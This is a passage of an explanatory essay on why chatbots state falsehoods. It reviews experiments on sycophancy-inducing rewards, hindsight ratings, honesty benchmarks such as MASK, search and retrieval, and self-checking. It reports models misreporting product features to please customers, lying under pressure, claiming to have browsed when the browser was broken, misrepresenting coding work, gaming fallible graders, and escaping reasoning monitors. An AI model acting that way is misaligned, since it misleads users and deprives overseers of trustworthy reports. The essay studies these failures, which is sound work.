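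The index can also mislead when beliefs barely vary. On a second set of scenarios, *Machine Bullshit* gives GPT-4o-mini an index of 0.952 and GPT-4o one of 0.987, close to complete indifference. But the researchers used only scenarios in which the product had a stated flaw, and a "yes" claim meant that the assistant disclosed it. A model that correctly believed in every flaw would have nearly constant beliefs, so the correlation could be close to zero even if the model disclosed most of the flaws. The correlations printed beside these figures, −0.48 and −0.13, would give indexes of 0.52 and 0.87, so some of the numbers must be wrong, though the result from the shop doesn't depend on them.

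### How far the shop result reaches

The shop experiment is the clearest evidence so far that training can make a model misreport facts it has been given. But it used two small models, Llama-3-8b and the older Llama-2-7b, and its reward was based only on satisfaction at the end of the conversation, whereas commercial developers combine several rewards.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained these assistants on ratings from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played the customer in place of a human. Real people may be harder to please, since the simulated customers mostly gave the trained assistants 5 out of 5, while participants in a later test gave a similarly trained assistant 3.74 on average.

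The belief measurements are rough because they rely on the probability of the answer's first token, and because the question offered only "yes" and "no", whereas the claims could also be uncertain. A model that had no information about a feature therefore had to favor one of them. This is less of a problem where the table showed that the feature was absent, because "no" was then correct.

An AI judge classified the assistant's claims, and the same kind of judge counted four sorts of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and "paltering", or misleading people with true statements, as the vacuum cleaner answer did. All four became more common in the shop after training. When 1,200 people looked for them in other scenarios, their agreement with one another was only 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge matched the majority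 view in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, but the majority view is a weak standard when people hardly agree. One example of weasel words, "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases", could be a fair summary of weak evidence. These doubts affect the counts of misleading language much more than the table of claims, because judging whether an assistant said that a television had 8K resolution is far easier.

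The shop also never had a customer who hoped to hear "no", so the trained assistant may have learned to please people, or it may have learned simply to say "yes" about features. Customers who wanted, for example, a television without internet access could have shown which. Either would be a disposition to serve something other than truth, but only the first would follow the listener's wishes.

Training raised the rate of paltering by 57.8 per cent in the shop but by only about 8 per cent across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant. A conflict of interest in the prompt could also increase such behaviour without further training. When the researchers told models to serve both the user and a company with its own interests, unverified claims rose by about 26 per cent in GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

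### When customers find out what they bought

If a customer rates the assistant straight after the conversation and can't see the feature table, a false "yes" earns the same reward as a true one. The reward depends on what the assistant says, not on what the table contains, so it gives the assistant no reason to let the table affect its answer.

Liang and colleagues delayed the rating. The customer first decides what to buy, a simulator then reveals whether the product had the feature, and the customer rates the assistant only after that, so a false "yes" tends to earn a bad rating. They trained one copy of each model on immediate ratings and another on these hindsight ratings. Both copies had the feature table, so they were rewarded differently but had the same information.

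The researchers scored the outcome for the customer separately from the rating. Buying a product without the required feature counted as −1, buying nothing as 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product as 1. More expensive suitable products scored less. When Llama-2-7b was trained on immediate ratings, it received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average outcome was −0.71. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, its average rating was only 0.41, but the average outcome rose to 0.18. The simulator didn't have to be especially good, since the average outcome was still 0.12 when the small model behind the assistant also simulated the outcomes.

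They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8b on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome for the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on choosing to return the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two assistants almost the same rating until they learned what they had bought. A company that collected only the first ratings could not have told which assistant was better.

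These results support the view that the assistant had a disposition to please, and they also show where it came from. The original training had no correction route, because being wrong did not affect the reward. This produced an assistant that behaved as if it were indifferent to truth, and adding a correction route largely removed the behaviour. The two explanations therefore describe different stages of one process, since a missing correction route during training can cause a careless disposition afterwards.

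Ratings given in hindsight can also miss harm from false answers. In the study with people, participants who didn't buy anything learned nothing further, so their ratings would not reflect a false "no" that put them off a suitable product. Harm from a medical or financial answer may take years to appear, or may never be traceable to the answer.

Training in the shop changed behaviour elsewhere only a little. One measure of sycophancy is how much answers shift when a user's preferences change, with lower scores being better. Llama-3-8b scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training with immediate ratings, and 0.667 after training with hindsight.

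### Rewarding "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of reward Kalai and colleagues had argued for. They gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false answer. For comparison, they trained another copy with a simpler rule that also gave −1 for abstaining.

Their training method has the model try each question several times and makes the tries that score above the group's average more likely in future. Suppose it tries twice, abstaining once and giving a false answer once. Under the simpler rule both tries score −1, so there is nothing to choose between them. Under the three-way rule they score 0 and −1, the average is −0.5, and the model becomes more likely to abstain. More generally, if a group of $G$ tries contains $R$ right answers and $W$ false ones, the average reward is

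$$\frac{R-W}{G}$$

and abstaining beats it whenever false answers outnumber right ones. The model doesn't need to be told which questions are beyond it, because its own failures show this.

The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B without a search tool, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The abstention figures are the total minus the other two figures.

| Training | Right | False | Abstained |
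|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Simpler right-or-not reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Rewarding only right answers produced more of them, but it also eliminated abstention and raised the share of false answers by ten percentage points. The three-way reward cut false answers by more than half and lost about one right answer in a hundred. On one of the question sets, with retrieved documents in the prompt, it reduced false answers from 43.5 to 19.4 per cent and raised right ones from 48.8 to 56.6 per cent. Wei and colleagues' truthfulness score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of false ones, rose from 5.3 to 37.2.

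On questions so hard that almost no version of the model got them right, the version trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5 per cent of the time and gave false answers to the rest. The version trained with the simpler reward gave false answers to nearly all of them.

This is strong evidence for the guessing explanation, at least in small models. Both copies were trained on the same questions, and the main difference was whether abstaining scored as badly as a wrong answer. The tests provide little evidence about flattery, because nobody in them hoped for a particular answer. The method also needs questions with known answers and a grader that can recognise them, so developers can't apply it directly to everything people ask a chatbot.

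### When the user has an opinion

Sycophancy is the most obvious sign of a disposition to please, but a model may also change its answer because it treats the user's opinion as evidence. This is sensible when the model has little evidence of its own. For example, a user who says that an obscure cricket club began in 1891 may well be a member who knows its history. It is harder to excuse a model that drops a well-supported answer because the user disagrees.

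Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tested a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on 100 true-or-false questions about subjects such as science, capitals and common myths. They asked each question twice, once alone and once with a user's opinion attached. The opinion changed the answer 23 per cent of the time. They also noticed that the model often argued for one answer in its written reasoning, then gave the opposite one on its final line. This mismatch is hard to explain by missing information, although written reasoning isn't a direct record of what happens inside a model.

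They then trained the model with a reward that uses no correct answers, based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec devised in 2004 to encourage honest replies to surveys. The model answers each question 64 times, each time also predicting what percentage of people would answer "true". An answer scores higher if it is more common among the 64 than the predictions implied. If 60 per cent of the answers are "true" and the predictions were all 50 per cent, then "true" scores log(0.6/0.5), about 0.18, while "false" scores log(0.4/0.5), about −0.22. A second part of the reward depends on how accurate the predictions are. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough group, repeating the user's view scores lower on average than an honest answer.

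After this training, the user's opinion changed SmolLM3's answer only 4 per cent of the time. The model's accuracy rose from 80 to 93 per cent when the user gave an opinion, and fell by two percentage points when the user gave none. But the method made little or no difference on this test for three of the four other models, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, when they answered under an ordinary prompt. Qwen3 had less room to improve, since it already changed its answer only 10 per cent of the time before the training.

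There is also some doubt about why the method works. Rewarding accurate predictions alone reduced sycophancy nearly as much, which the theory doesn't explain. Training SmolLM3 on labelled examples with irrelevant opinions attached did slightly better, cutting the changes to 1 per cent using about an eightieth of the computation.

The "truth serum" reward depends on the model's own beliefs, not on the facts, so the name can mislead. If the model has learned a popular myth, an honest answer repeats the myth. Mytsyk and colleagues also show that the reward can't distinguish a group of truthful answers from one in which every answer is the exact opposite, so they rely on the model starting out mostly truthful. This training can strengthen the link between what a model believes and what it says, but it doesn't tie those beliefs to the facts.

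### Is truth missing from the reward?

In *The Polite Liar*, Bentley DeVilling calls RLHF "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". A gradient is the direction in which training adjusts a model's parameters, so the claim is that nothing in the reward pushes the model towards true answers. DeVilling offers illustrations but no experiments. In one, a chatbot estimates when a parcel will arrive without access to shipping records, because raters prefer an estimate to an admission of ignorance.

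DeVilling's claim describes the shop well when customers rate the assistant immediately. It doesn't describe hindsight ratings or the three-way reward, both of which penalise false statements. It is also too strong for ordinary ratings. Raters who see Lyon named as the capital of France will mark the answer down, so truth does affect the reward on that question, though not on questions where raters can't or don't check the answer. A narrower version of the claim is therefore plausible, in which the reward favours sounding right over being right when raters can't tell the difference.

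Developers now say they want truthful models. OpenAI warned against sycophancy in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and ranked giving no answer above giving a wrong one. Anthropic asks Claude to be truthful and calibrated, and rules out even white lies, in the constitution it published in January 2026. These documents count against Hicks, Humphries and Slater's premise that developers design chatbots to produce convincing text and that truth is no part of the design. DeVilling anticipates this reply and points out that Anthropic's earlier training principles included truthfulness while the human ratings still favoured helpfulness.

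A written aim affects a model only through training, and training can produce behavior that conflicts with the aim. In April 2025, two months after publishing its warning about sycophancy, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had combined to weaken the signal that kept sycophancy in check. This resembles the shop experiment on a commercial scale, though without a controlled comparison. It also shows why the company's attitude is a poor predictor of the model's answers, since OpenAI had wanted a model that didn't flatter.

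### Tests of honesty under pressure

Developers can also overestimate a model's honesty by testing its accuracy instead. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 honesty tests, which checked whether models gave accurate and factual information. A model can improve on such a test just by learning more facts.

MASK tries to separate lying from being mistaken by comparing a model's neutral answer with its statement under pressure, for example when it has to write publicity for a client with something to hide. The test repeats the neutral question several times and, for many questions, also checks related answers for consistency. A statement under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts a stable neutral answer. If the neutral answer is wrong and the model gives the same answer under pressure, the model counts as inaccurate but honest.

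In early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that Grok 2 lied in 63.0 per cent of 1,500 such cases, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). In a forum post also called *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers say that other versions of their measure gave weaker correlations. They are confident only that honesty does not improve with scale.

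Later models did much better. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private cases, reports the percentage in which a model did not lie. The highest scores are just over 96 per cent. These are some of the others:

| Model | Did not lie |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) | 87.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 82.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.3% |
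| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 53.0% |
| o3-mini (High) | 46.8% |

All of these models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, but the differences between them are still informative. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both strong models, released within months of each other and trained on enormous amounts of text, yet one lied about nine times as often as the other. A lack of concern for truth shared by all language models can't explain that difference. Ren and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to design decisions and fine-tuning, which is plausible, although nobody outside the companies can compare the training directly.

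Extra thinking helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet considerably, but o3-mini scored slightly lower at its high reasoning setting than at its low one.

The scores make the models look somewhat more honest than they are, because Scale Labs counts an evasive answer, or a model with no stable belief, as not lying. These make up roughly 25 to 35 per cent of cases. *Smarter models lie less*, a forum post which points out that scores on the benchmark were already close to the maximum, objects that models could therefore raise their scores by becoming more evasive or less consistent. Evasion may be a good response when a chatbot is asked to write false publicity, but it would fail a customer who asks whether a television has 8K resolution, even though it isn't a lie.

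A model that lies on MASK also isn't always trying to please the person it misleads. In more than a quarter of the private cases, the prompt gives the model a fact confidentially and encourages it to tell the user something else. In others, someone openly asks for disinformation. A model that complies may be following instructions, much as an actor or a press officer does. It is still disposed to serve an end other than truth, but that end is obedience to whoever wrote the prompt. Rewarding user satisfaction might do little to encourage such obedience.

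## Do falsehoods go away when a model can look things up and be checked?

If chatbots state falsehoods because they lack the facts, a search engine should get rid of most of them. If they are disposed to serve some end other than truth, they should go on stating falsehoods even when they have the right information, as the shop assistant did despite having its table of features. Hicks, Humphries and Slater predicted in 2024 that a database would not make ChatGPT much more accurate, while Fisher held that a chatbot stops bullshitting once it checks its answers. Most large chatbots can now search the web, so we can check both views against what happened.

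### From a question to a searched answer

Supplying a model with documents while it answers goes by the name of retrieval-augmented generation. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination to Truth*, single it out as a key technique in their review of 64 studies of fact-checking. A question from the search test by Cheng and colleagues shows how it works. It asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*, and the answer is *Grave of the Vampire*. A chatbot goes through four steps to find it:

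1. The model writes a query. It has to find out that David Chase created the series and then look for films he wrote. A search for his "first film" may lead to the first one he directed, which came out decades later.
2. The search engine returns pages or short extracts. These may be wrong, out of date or about something else.
3. The model reads the results, which the software has added to its text. It may take a date from the wrong row of a table, or see only an extract that leaves the film out.
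4. The model writes its answer. It may add details that no page supports, or name a more famous film despite having found the right one.

If either of the first two steps fails, the fact may not reach the model. The fact may have reached the model by the fourth step, so only an error there could be evidence of indifference.

Cheng and colleagues gave every model the same search engine. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8 per cent of questions correctly with an average of 3.4 searches per question, while GPT-5.1 answered 62.4 per cent correctly with 3.3. A gap that large must come from how the models search and use the results, or from what they had already learned in training.

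### The same model with and without search

The fairest comparison asks one model the same questions with and without search. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5 system card, the safety report released with the model, that gpt-5-thinking answered 55 per cent of the SimpleQA questions correctly from memory. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that it can reach 95.1 per cent with web search. They add that about 3 per cent of the test's own answers may be wrong, which leaves hardly any room for improvement. The two figures come from separate reports whose settings may have differed, but a gap of 40 points is far too large for that to explain. Search doesn't change the model's parameters or any attitude to truth they might contain.

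OpenAI also tested longer answers by having models write biographies of notable people and explain broad concepts, with browsing on and off. It used o3 with a browser to check each claim.

Fan and colleagues wrote a harder test, with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model added two follow-up questions to each. The model being tested had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automatic judge looked for the source, read its text and marked the claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, the judge marked a whole answer as a hallucination if it used a package or function that doesn't exist.

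The table shows the percentages that failed. The first four rows come from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Test | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Biographies | o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| Broad concepts | gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Broad concepts | o3 | 5.9% | 4.5% |
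| HalluHard | GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| HalluHard | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search removed about three-quarters of the errors in biographies but only a quarter to a third of those about broad concepts. The missing-information explanation predicts this difference, because the training text may mention some biographical facts only once but explain a broad concept on thousands of pages.

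Error rates depend on the model as well as on search. In biographies, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without search than o3 made with it. OpenAI says it trained the newer model both to browse better and to make fewer errors from memory. A model writing a biography can also leave out facts in which it has low confidence. This may be why the newer model improved so much on biographies but not on SimpleQA, where the model can't choose which facts it is asked about and o3 had already scored 54 per cent.

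Errors also remain in ordinary use when models can browse the web. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which used prompts typical of real conversations, 4.5 per cent of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, against 12.7 per cent of o3's. The newer model made about as many correct claims per answer as o3 (7.2 against 7.7), so it didn't reduce its errors just by saying less.

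Newer models have since replaced all of these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations that users had flagged as inaccurate. Outsiders can't easily judge such results. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

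### Real sources that don't support the claim

HalluHard's judge recorded separately whether a cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. One answer cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but claimed that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper stresses that its answers should not change over time. The next table shows both kinds of failure for questions about research papers, and a claim can fail in both ways.

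| Model | Source doesn't exist or is wrongly cited | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the invented references, but with GPT-5.2 half the claims still lacked support in the cited source. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model might see a title and a short extract and then fill in the rest. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, which probably accounts for much of the gap between them. If this is right, many of the failures are guesses about text the model never received rather than attempts to make an answer look well sourced, though a more careful model would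 have cited each paper only for what it had seen.

Research agents, which search for many minutes before they write a report, have made similar errors. In *Mind2Web 2*, a 2025 benchmark, OpenAI's Deep Research gave an answer its sources didn't support or cited a source wrongly in 23 per cent of tasks. It was the best system tested, and every other system made these errors in 50 per cent of tasks or more. The people who did the same tasks never invented a web address.

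The best-known embarrassments caused by these errors have been in law. Magesh and colleagues (2025) studied commercial legal research tools, which connect a model to databases of real decisions, and found that the tools still gave false answers and cited decisions that didn't support their claims. Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from that study. In HalluHard, general web search helped less with law than with medicine or research. With search, Claude's failure rate on legal questions fell from 44.8 to 33.0 per cent, while GPT-5.2-thinking's rose from 33.5 to 35.6, a change small enough to be chance. The answer to a legal question often depends on how a rule applies to unusual facts, and a search may find the rule without showing how it applies.

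The 2024 forecast was therefore wrong about short factual questions, where search raised a model's accuracy from about half to nearly 100%. It was closer to right about long answers with citations, where search at best halved the failures. Hicks, Humphries and Slater were also right that bad queries and misread results cause errors, though neither is a kind of indifference to truth.

### When a document contradicts what the model learned

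In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested whether a source constrains a model's answer by putting a false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about creative works. One such sentence was "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", when in fact Gus Trikonis directed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 per cent.

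The models' answers depended almost entirely on the sentence, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a chatbot uses a database only to make its own answer sound better. But the models also followed the sentence when they had good reason not to. On the best-known third of the questions, four of the five models still gave the false answer at least 94 per cent of the time. A live route can therefore make a model less accurate if it carries an error about something the training route had right.

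Earlier experiments had given conflicting results. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models ignored a contradicting passage about 47 per cent of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models accepted one about 96 per cent of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the quality of the passages. Longpre's team had swapped one name in a real text, so the rest of the passage still supported the original answer. Xie's team had used fluent new text that supported the false answer throughout. The difference in the models' ages may also have contributed.

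The models accepted the false sentence less often when they had already answered the question. When Jeripity Venkata asked the question first and then presented the false sentence as a new, conflicting source, Claude switched its answer 85.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0 per cent. All five models accepted falsehoods less often about well-known facts. The difference was largest for Llama 4 Maverick, which accepted them for 84.6 per cent of the obscure facts and 53.8 per cent of the famous ones. The guessing explanation predicts this pattern. A disposition to please would not explain why a model accepts a falsehood more readily about an obscure film than about a famous one.

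Instructions also made a large difference. The models followed the false sentence nearly every time when told to answer only from the document. When they were told to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to between 6 and 71 per cent, depending on the model.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that models' answers were hardest to change with a document when the facts were ones that change over time. This predicted models' resistance better than a fact's popularity did. The result is more worrying because those are the facts for which a recent document is most likely to be right. A model that names last year's mayor despite a news report about the new one is disregarding its source in favor of old information, and its answer is still wrong.

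### Can a model correct its own answer?

A search supplies facts but doesn't check the answer. The simplest check is to ask the model to review its own work.

A model that reviews its own answer without outside help gains no new facts. The review can still make better use of signs of doubt that the model already has, as Kalai and colleagues' two-answer safeguard did, but it can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

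Models can be worse at checking their claims once they have started an answer. Muru Zhang and colleagues described this effect in 2023 and called it snowballing. Asked whether a certain number was prime, a model would answer "No" before doing any working and then invent factors to justify it, although it could often recognise that the factors were wrong when asked about them separately. Missing information can't explain the invented factors. A tendency to please the user can't either, because the user had expressed no preference.

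Reasoning models work through a problem before they reply, so they can abandon a bad start before the user sees it. OpenAI says reinforcement learning teaches its models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. In HalluHard, reasoning helped some models a good deal and others not at all. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's failure rate fell from 46.4 per cent without thinking to 25.7 per cent at the highest setting, though the low setting (28.8) did better than the medium one (33.5). Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45 per cent at every setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning mode did no better than its ordinary mode across the whole test. Fan and colleagues point out that models that think more also write longer answers with more claims, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

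Errors still spread through a conversation. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the false references in a model's first answer appeared again in later answers, and failure rates on questions that needed citations tended to rise from one turn to the next. Failure rates tended to fall in programming conversations, which began with broad requests and narrowed to particular bugs, giving the model fewer chances to make things up.

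Outside feedback helps more because it can give the model information it lacked. HalluHard's judge, for example, could check an answer before it goes out. It finds the cited source, fetches the text and compares it with the claim. On about 120 claims, its verdict on whether the source supported the claim matched two human readers' joint verdict 87.9 per cent of the time, while the readers agreed with each other 92.5 per cent of the time. The searches for ten answers cost about 11 US cents, plus the judging model's fees.

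The judge ran on a version of GPT-5-mini, a model that failed about three-quarters of the time when it answered HalluHard's questions from memory. If GPT-5-mini can judge claims nearly as well as a postgraduate student when given the source, then its failures from memory can't be due mainly to general carelessness about truth. But judging a claim is easier than writing one, and a sample of ten answers is small.

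Models don't always check their answers even when they can. According to a blog post by the training company Data Science Dojo, Claude Opus 4.7 verified between 7 and 33 per cent of its answers on a task where it could keep notes and learn from feedback, while Claude Fable 5 verified up to 73 per cent in its strongest runs. The post is a secondhand account, and its figures measure how often the models checked, not how many errors they removed. Still, the figures suggest that newer models check more of their answers when they can.

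### Training on tasks that a computer can check

Developers can also build the check into training. The model writes a program, which is run against a set of tests, or a proof in a formal language, which a proof checker accepts only if every step follows from the rules. A program that merely looks right fails its tests, and a persuasive proof with a gap earns no reward. In the shop, by contrast, a false "yes" earned the same rating as a true one.

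If such training made a model generally more concerned with being right, its accuracy should improve on open factual questions too. But practice at proofs can't teach a model facts such as when Adam Kalai was born. The SimpleQA scores fit this, since gpt-5-thinking was a much stronger reasoner than GPT-4o but answered only 11 percentage points more of the questions correctly from memory, and one point more than o3.

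These limits appear even in programming. A package is ready-made code that a program can load by name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five recent models and found that between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the package names they mentioned did not exist. The best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.6 per cent, so two years of heavy training on code seem to have made little difference, although the newer group included two small, cheap models. As with birthdays, a model can't work out registered package names from general principles. Trying to install the package would usually expose the error. But an attacker who notices a name that models often invent can publish malicious code under it, and then the installation succeeds.

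Liu and colleagues argue that checks based on running code work because programs have exact rules, and that these checks don't readily carry over to subjects without such rules. There is no comparable way to test a paragraph of history and find which sentence is false.

A readiness to admit failure might carry over, provided that training rewards it. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks it could not complete, for instance by disabling its web browser or removing an image the question depended on, and rewarded it for saying so. The next table compares gpt-5-thinking with o3.

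| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answered deceptively when the browser was broken | 61% | 11% |
| Answered deceptively when the image was missing | 87% | 9% |
| Misrepresented its work on a coding task | 47% | 17% |
| Recognised questions that have no good answer (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, which comes from outside researchers, so the habit only partly carried over. The problem also continued after GPT-5. In a similar test where the search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did.

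A broken browser leaves the model without a route to the facts, but that doesn't explain the deceptive answers, because the model had received the error message. It wrote as though it had looked something up, much as ChatGPT did when it told Steven Schwartz that it had double-checked *Varghese*. OpenAI's explanation is that models may learn to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. Automatic checks can therefore produce a disposition to misreport when they test only part of what the model says. For example, a grader that runs the program but never reads the summary won't penalize false claims in the summary.

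Fan and colleagues cite Song and colleagues (2025), who warn that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. In a short test by Fan and colleagues, thinking made GPT-5.2 abstain more and DeepSeek's model abstain less. So checking answers automatically does not by itself make a model more candid.

### Sorting the errors that remain

If a model finds a relevant page and still says something false, either the source was wrong, the model misread it, or the model disregarded it. Only the last kind of error can support the view that chatbots are disposed to be indifferent to truth.

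The models repeated nearly all of Jeripity Venkata's false sentences, which shows how easily errors of the first kind occur. Repeating a bad source isn't in itself indifference to truth, but a careful reader would have questioned a sentence about a famous film that contradicted everything else they had read.

Misreading is also common, even when nobody has a stake in the answer. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on small artificial worlds whose every detail the researchers know. Strong models were almost always right about whether an object was present, but Claude Opus 4.6 got 20.1 per cent of the questions about causes wrong and GPT-5.5 got 25.3 per cent wrong. Accuracy also depended on the layout of the description, which a disposition to please would not explain. When the researchers presented a world as a grid, every model's accuracy on one kind of question about rotation fell to nearly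 zero, though the models could still report which objects were there.

Liu and colleagues give an invented example of the third kind. A user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The model retrieves an article explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital, but it still goes along with the user's mistake and replies that the capital is Freedstadt.

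Real errors are harder to sort. HalluHard's category of unsupported claims mixes PDFs that the model couldn't open with passages it misread and details it made up. Cheng and colleagues' test of supplied documents narrows the possible causes, because the whole text is in the prompt, the document counts as correct, and the writers avoided questions that need expertise or mathematics. By March 2026 the best score was 76.2 per cent, by GPT-5.2, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. Roughly a quarter of even the leading model's answers therefore failed although the facts were in the prompt, because the model either misread the document or went beyond it.

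To separate those two, a benchmark would need both a neutral question about each passage and users who hope for opposite answers, and none of these benchmarks has both. Another approach is to look inside the model. *MemoReason* (2026) describes work by Tighidet and colleagues, who found that activations can predict whether a model will answer from memory or from the document when the two conflict. That could identify answers in which a model relied on memory instead of its source, but it wouldn't explain why the model did so.

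The clearest examples of disregard for truth come from tests that give the model a reason to misreport. Anthropic found that when its Mythos 5.1 model judged the harm to be low, it complied more often than other recent Claude models with prompts to assert claims it knew were false. Such tests show that the tendency exists, but not how many everyday errors it causes.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 allow a rough estimate of how many false replies involve deception. OpenAI used a monitor to check the written reasoning behind a large set of typical ChatGPT conversations for replies that misrepresented what the model had thought or done. The monitor flagged about 4.8 per cent of o3's replies and 2.1 per cent of gpt-5-thinking's. In the separate check of typical prompts, 22.0 per cent of o3's replies and 4.8 per cent of gpt-5-thinking's contained at least one major false claim. Even if every flagged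 reply also contained a major false claim, which is unlikely, deception of this kind would account for about a fifth of o3's faulty replies and less than half of gpt-5-thinking's. But the monitor can find only what appears in the written reasoning, so it would miss a model that had learned to give the answer users want to hear without reasoning about it.
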